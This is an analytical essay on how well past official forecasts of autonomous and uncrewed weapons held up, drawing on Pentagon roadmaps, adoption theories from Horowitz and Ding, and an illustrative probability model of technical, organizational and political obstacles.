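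### Selva's decade

In August 2016, General Paul Selva estimated that a robot able to decide for itself whether to kill was about a decade away. According to the Washington Free Beacon, he was passing on what technologists had told Pentagon leaders. The estimate was about when engineers could build such a robot, not whether the armed forces would buy one.

Selva's forecast was good as a prediction about engineering, but how good depends on how well the robots have to work. By August 2026, Russia had reportedly spent at least several months using drones that choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy had been picking out radars since the 1990s, though, and Russia's drones do not seem able to tell a military target from a market reliably. Selva also used more than one standard. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he said in January 2016 that the military could already build autonomous vehicles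 for the air, the ground and under water, and that this raised the question of whether Americans were willing to let them attack an enemy.

Selva also forecast what governments would do. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), a Military.com article, reported that the US military had already decided it did not want to fight that way. Rosenberg and Markoff added that Selva thought someone else very likely would. Both predictions have held up on the public record. Anyone who took "a decade away" to mean that American units would have the weapon by 2026 would have been wrong, partly about its reliability and partly about the politics, since officials had said they did not want it.

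Robert Work made a bolder prediction that autumn, saying that for life-and-death decisions "there will always be a man in the loop". The prediction has held for American attack weapons, as far as outsiders can tell, but it was already untrue of missile defenses such as the Phalanx.

### The Pentagon's roadmaps

The Pentagon has published a series of roadmaps for uncrewed systems, each covering about 25 years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), the 2005 edition forecast that over the next two decades uncrewed aircraft, some of them "near-sentient robots", would be able to carry cargo, strike at long range and fight other aircraft.

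That period ended in 2025 without such aircraft in service. The closest were the LUCAS attack drone and jets, still in development, that were designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The forecasters were wrong about the software, which was nowhere near sentient. They were also wrong about the Pentagon, which ended the Air Force and Navy's joint combat drone program, the most obvious route to an uncrewed bomber, six months after the roadmap came out.

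The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* was more modest. It ranked the missions that commanders most wanted uncrewed systems to do: reconnaissance, identifying and marking targets, clearing mines and bombs, and detecting chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. None of these requires a machine to decide whom to attack. The ranking has held up well, since surveillance drones and bomb-disposal robots were used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the roadmap mostly listed needs that commanders already had, which is much easier than predicting when a military service will buy something new. The 2013 edition is also hard to score, because a Pentagon official described it in DVIDS's *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* as a "technological vision", which implies no delivery dates.

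In the edition for 2017 to 2042, the Department of Defense made one prediction precise enough to check. It expected to finish a substantive update of Directive 3000.09 in late 2017 that would clarify definitions and procedures without changing the policy's direction. The update did roughly that, but it came in January 2023, five years late, even though it required no engineering. Political caution may have contributed to the delay, though there seems to be little reason to fear an update that kept the policy's direction.

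The same roadmap, a 25-year plan, contains one of the strongest official statements in favor of the fear explanation. It calls a lack of trust among troops "and the wider public" a "major roadblock" to developing and using autonomous systems. It also cites the UN talks on autonomous weapons and warns that a treaty, if the United States followed it, would severely limit such weapons. No treaty has followed. The roadmap names no program that public distrust had stopped, and its remedies are better testing and software that can explain its decisions, which suggests that reliability was at least as much of a concern as public fear.

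### The Air Force's flight plan

In the summer of 2009, the Air Force published a flight plan for uncrewed aircraft covering the years through 2047. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the planners predicted aircraft that would take off and land by themselves, avoid bad weather and threats, and fly as wingmen to crewed aircraft, using weapons autonomously inside dense air defenses. They also thought one pilot might direct a swarm.

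The planners wanted a medium-sized aircraft with swappable equipment by 2020, developed from the MQ-X, the planned successor to the Reaper. They planned for full autonomy after 2025. They assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford it. They also wanted crewed aircraft able to reach the same targets, in case leaders lacked the political will to let machines strike alone.

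The plan failed at its first step, long before that question arose. In February 2012 Lieutenant General Larry James, who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance, said "we don't see a need to invest in MQ-X" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No MQ-X*). *USAF says adios to MQ-X* (2012) explained that the Air Force would upgrade its Reapers and watch how the Navy's carrier drone turned out. The Navy later made that drone a tanker. In February 2014, less than five years into the flight plan's 38-year schedule, the Air Force formally replaced it with *RPA Vector* (2014). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-Next* page records that the Air Force was still not looking for a direct replacement for the Reaper in August 2021. It did not approve the requirements for a successor until May 2026.

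Armed Forces Journal's *Unloved Aerial Vehicles* argues that the Air Force's priorities were to blame. In 2012 the service cut its Reaper purchases and put new Global Hawks into storage, but made no similar cuts to crewed aircraft. Its Air Combat Command published a strategic plan that called a new fighter and a new bomber a "must" and did not mention uncrewed aircraft. The article is a commentary that airs a grievance, and James had a reasonable point that upgraded Reapers could do the job the Air Force then had. But the MQ-X was a remotely piloted aircraft, so fear of machines that choose their own targets is a poor explanation for its end.

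| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 roadmap: robots that do long-range strike and air combat within two decades | Prototypes, and one-way drones sent to chosen coordinates | Technology and organization |
| 2007 roadmap: reconnaissance, target identification and mine clearing come first | Much of the work that uncrewed systems did | Small, because it predicted little |
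| 2009 flight plan: a modular successor to the Reaper by 2020 | Dropped in 2012; requirements for a successor approved in 2026 | Organization, including money |
| Selva, 2016: a fully independent lethal robot possible in about a decade | Russian drones reportedly choose targets, unreliably | Small on technology; American policy kept it from being a forecast of adoption |
| 2017 roadmap: directive updated in late 2017, direction unchanged | Updated in January 2023, direction unchanged | Organization |

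Five forecasts are too few for statistics, and the categories are matters of judgment. In these five, officials were reasonably good at predicting what engineers could do but bad at predicting what their own departments would finish.

### Two theories of how armies adopt things

Michael Horowitz offered a reason for that pattern in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it, for example in recruiting, training or the way a force fights.

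Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major reorganization, so most navies never adopted them and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them. Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require less reorganization, and Horowitz thought they would become easier to acquire as information spread and costs fell. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for groups with settled methods to adopt, and Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it and the Provisional IRA did not. Old ways of doing things can be a handicap. When Britain launched the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, Germany gained ground because it had no large outdated fleet to give up.

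Applied to autonomous weapons, the theory would have predicted quick adoption of LUCAS, which was cheap and required little of the units that fired it. It would have predicted trouble for a stealthy drone meant to take over bombing from the Navy's pilots, and for the Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones. It fits Russia's Molniya, which volunteers with no old aircraft to protect built in garages. It fits the Russian army less well, because that large, old institution was apparently the first to use such drones in numbers, which the theory can't explain without taking the war into account.

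The theory's weak point is measurement. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure their resistance to change, and argued that size was a better measure. If researchers cannot agree on how to measure willingness to change, they can use it to explain almost any delay after the fact. The dispute hardly matters for the Pentagon, which is both old and enormous. Horowitz also does not exclude fear. Albert Chavez's review of the book quotes him as counting domestic politics and international norms among the relevant factors, and as saying that capacity gives a more complete picture.

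Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, focuses on the economy rather than the army. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that countries gain power more by spreading a technology widely than by inventing it. Around 1900 the United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery. But by 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per factory worker as Britain or Germany, because it had trained so many ordinary mechanical engineers.

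In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) applied the idea to war. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other technologies more valuable. Their main case is electricity. Inventors had a practical dynamo by 1871, but electrical equipment took many decades to spread through armies and navies, partly because everything had to be redesigned around it. Factories that swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.

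Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not build on that lead because its civilian electrical industry was weak. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If the parallel holds, Russia's early use of drones that choose their own targets is weak evidence of which armed forces will eventually use them most.

Ding's argument would have led a forecaster to discount the X-47B's carrier landing in 2013 and to ask who would train the crews, write the software and build the aircraft in quantity. It would also have predicted an American advantage, which is only half right because the United States leads in AI research but not in making commercial drones. Ding counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China. But Steckler reports that Chinese companies supply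 90 percent of the American commercial drone market and more than 80 percent of the world's.

Neither theory gives dates. Both are better at predicting which armed forces and weapons will move first than how long they will take.

### Three gates

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which obstacle a forecaster blames. Suppose a weapon program must overcome three obstacles within ten years. The chance that the weapon works well enough is 0.4, that a service buys it in numbers and trains units is 0.3, and that politicians and senior officials permit it is 0.8. Multiplying these gives a 0.096 chance of overcoming all three.

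| Case | Technical | Adoption | Political | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Political gate removed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Adoption gate doubled | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Fear removed from all three gates | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.225 |

Removing the political gate altogether raises the chance by only a quarter, while making the services twice as willing to adopt the weapon doubles it. On these numbers, someone who wants more autonomous weapons would gain more by persuading the services than by winning over the public.

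The result depends on the starting figures. Someone who thinks politics stops most programs might set the probability of passing that gate at 0.3, and removing the gate would then more than triple the overall chance. The record of cancelled programs is a reason to set the probability high, but it isn't enough to determine an exact figure.

A better objection in defense of the fear explanation is that fear may act inside the other gates. Officials who dread headlines might demand a lower error rate than they otherwise would, and the result would look like a technical failure. Ambitious officers might avoid the subject, which would look like a lack of interest from the services. The last row of the table assumes that both happen, and that without fear the technical gate would be 0.5 and the adoption gate 0.45. The chance of success then more than doubles, to 0.225. In 2019, Jack Shanahan's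 office rushed to soften the Army's ATLAS notice, which suggests that fear did sometimes work this way, though in that case it changed only the wording.

The gates are also not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. War makes all three more likely to open. Suppose the chance of a major war during the ten years is one in four, and the gates' probabilities are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.95 with a war and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.75 without one. Their averages are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. But the chance of success is about 0.50 with a war and 0.034 without one, both far from their weighted average of 0.15. That average is about half again as high as the 0.096 that simple multiplication gives.

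### Rules for the next forecast

The war example is the reason to make one forecast for peace and another for war, and to give the chance of war separately. The kind of war also affects how quickly equipment arrives. American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, despite urgent requests, because the war did not threaten the survival of the United States. Delays can occur even in a war for survival. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, although the aircraft was decades old and Ukrainian pilots began training soon after the decision.

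Software and vehicles also need separate forecasts. Adding Claude to Maven reportedly sped up targeting a great deal without requiring new aircraft. Vehicles need motors, batteries, factories and spare parts. The Army's THAAD missile defense system took 16 years from its contract in 1992 to its first fielding in 2008. LUCAS took less than a year, but it is a far simpler weapon.

A demonstration is weak evidence that units will have the weapon soon. Steckler writes that Replicator delivered its drones without new doctrine or new units to use them. Training also takes time. The Army needs at least a year to train operators of its larger drones. Its new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective at the front. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean a prototype, a purchase or a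 trained unit, because years can separate them.

### What people forecast now

The official forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are ambitious. Hegseth's AI strategy says AI will redefine "the character of military affairs over the next decade". SkyFoundry, an Army partnership with private companies, aims to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years. Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

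The command's target is more credible than the drone target. A headquarters can be declared open with a small staff and few drones, so the command has a fair chance of meeting its date. Millions of drones in three years would require a manufacturing base that the United States does not have, and Replicator missed a target of thousands.

Steckler expects large numbers of cheap drones steered by people and far fewer large autonomous aircraft. He thinks that persuading officers and sergeants across the force could take years. Ding, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), again emphasized how well a country spreads new technology. Both forecasts fit the past record better than the official ones do, which is not surprising, since both men based their forecasts on that record.

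### Why the old record may mislead

The argument against relying on that record is that the technology has fundamentally changed. Engineers built LOCAAS and Brimstone to recognize a short list of vehicles. Today's general models improve across many tasks at once, and an army can send an improvement to thousands of drones as a software update. AI might also speed up drafting contracts, writing code and running simulated tests. If so, forecasts based on how long people took to do this work will overestimate development times.

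This argument is strong for the technical gate and for software that runs in data centers, where the Maven figures already support it. It is weaker for small drones, which cannot run the largest models onboard, and weaker still for training and manufacturing. Steckler notes that the pace of human evaluators limits how fast the Pentagon can validate a weapon, and faster software does not help much if people still have to watch the trials. Ding and Dafoe describe factory owners who had excellent electric motors for years before they rearranged their buildings. In the invented example, a perfect weapon raises the chance of success only from 0.096 to 0.24, because the services and the politicians can still reject it.

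Better technology could also make public opinion matter more. Most of the weapons in the record ran into technical or organizational obstacles before the public had anything to object to. If AI removes those obstacles, more programs will reach the point where they need political approval, and officials will have to defend real weapons that attack people. A low estimate of fear's past effect would then not be a reliable way to predict its future effect.

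Several developments would show which gate is moving:

- Trained units. The Pentagon's leaders gave themselves until December 4, 2026, to direct the services on career fields for robotics, according to Vincent. The number of people who enter those fields, and whether they win promotion, will reveal more than the number of drones bought.
- Buying compared with research. In its fiscal 2017 request for uncrewed systems, the Pentagon asked for about $2.0 billion for each. A rising share for buying would mean that weapons are leaving the laboratory.
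- Test results against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming, and the number of people the Pentagon employs to run such tests.
- Approvals and waivers reported to Congress under Directive 3000.09. A run of approvals for weapons that attack people would mean the political gate is open.
- Orders in Ukraine for drones that choose their own targets, since its army buys what works and quickly drops what does not.
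- The official response to the first well-documented case of an American autonomous weapon killing the wrong people. If the Pentagon fixes the software and carries on, as the Army did with the Patriot, fear is a weak brake. If Congress halts the program while the commanders who use it still want it, fear is a strong one.
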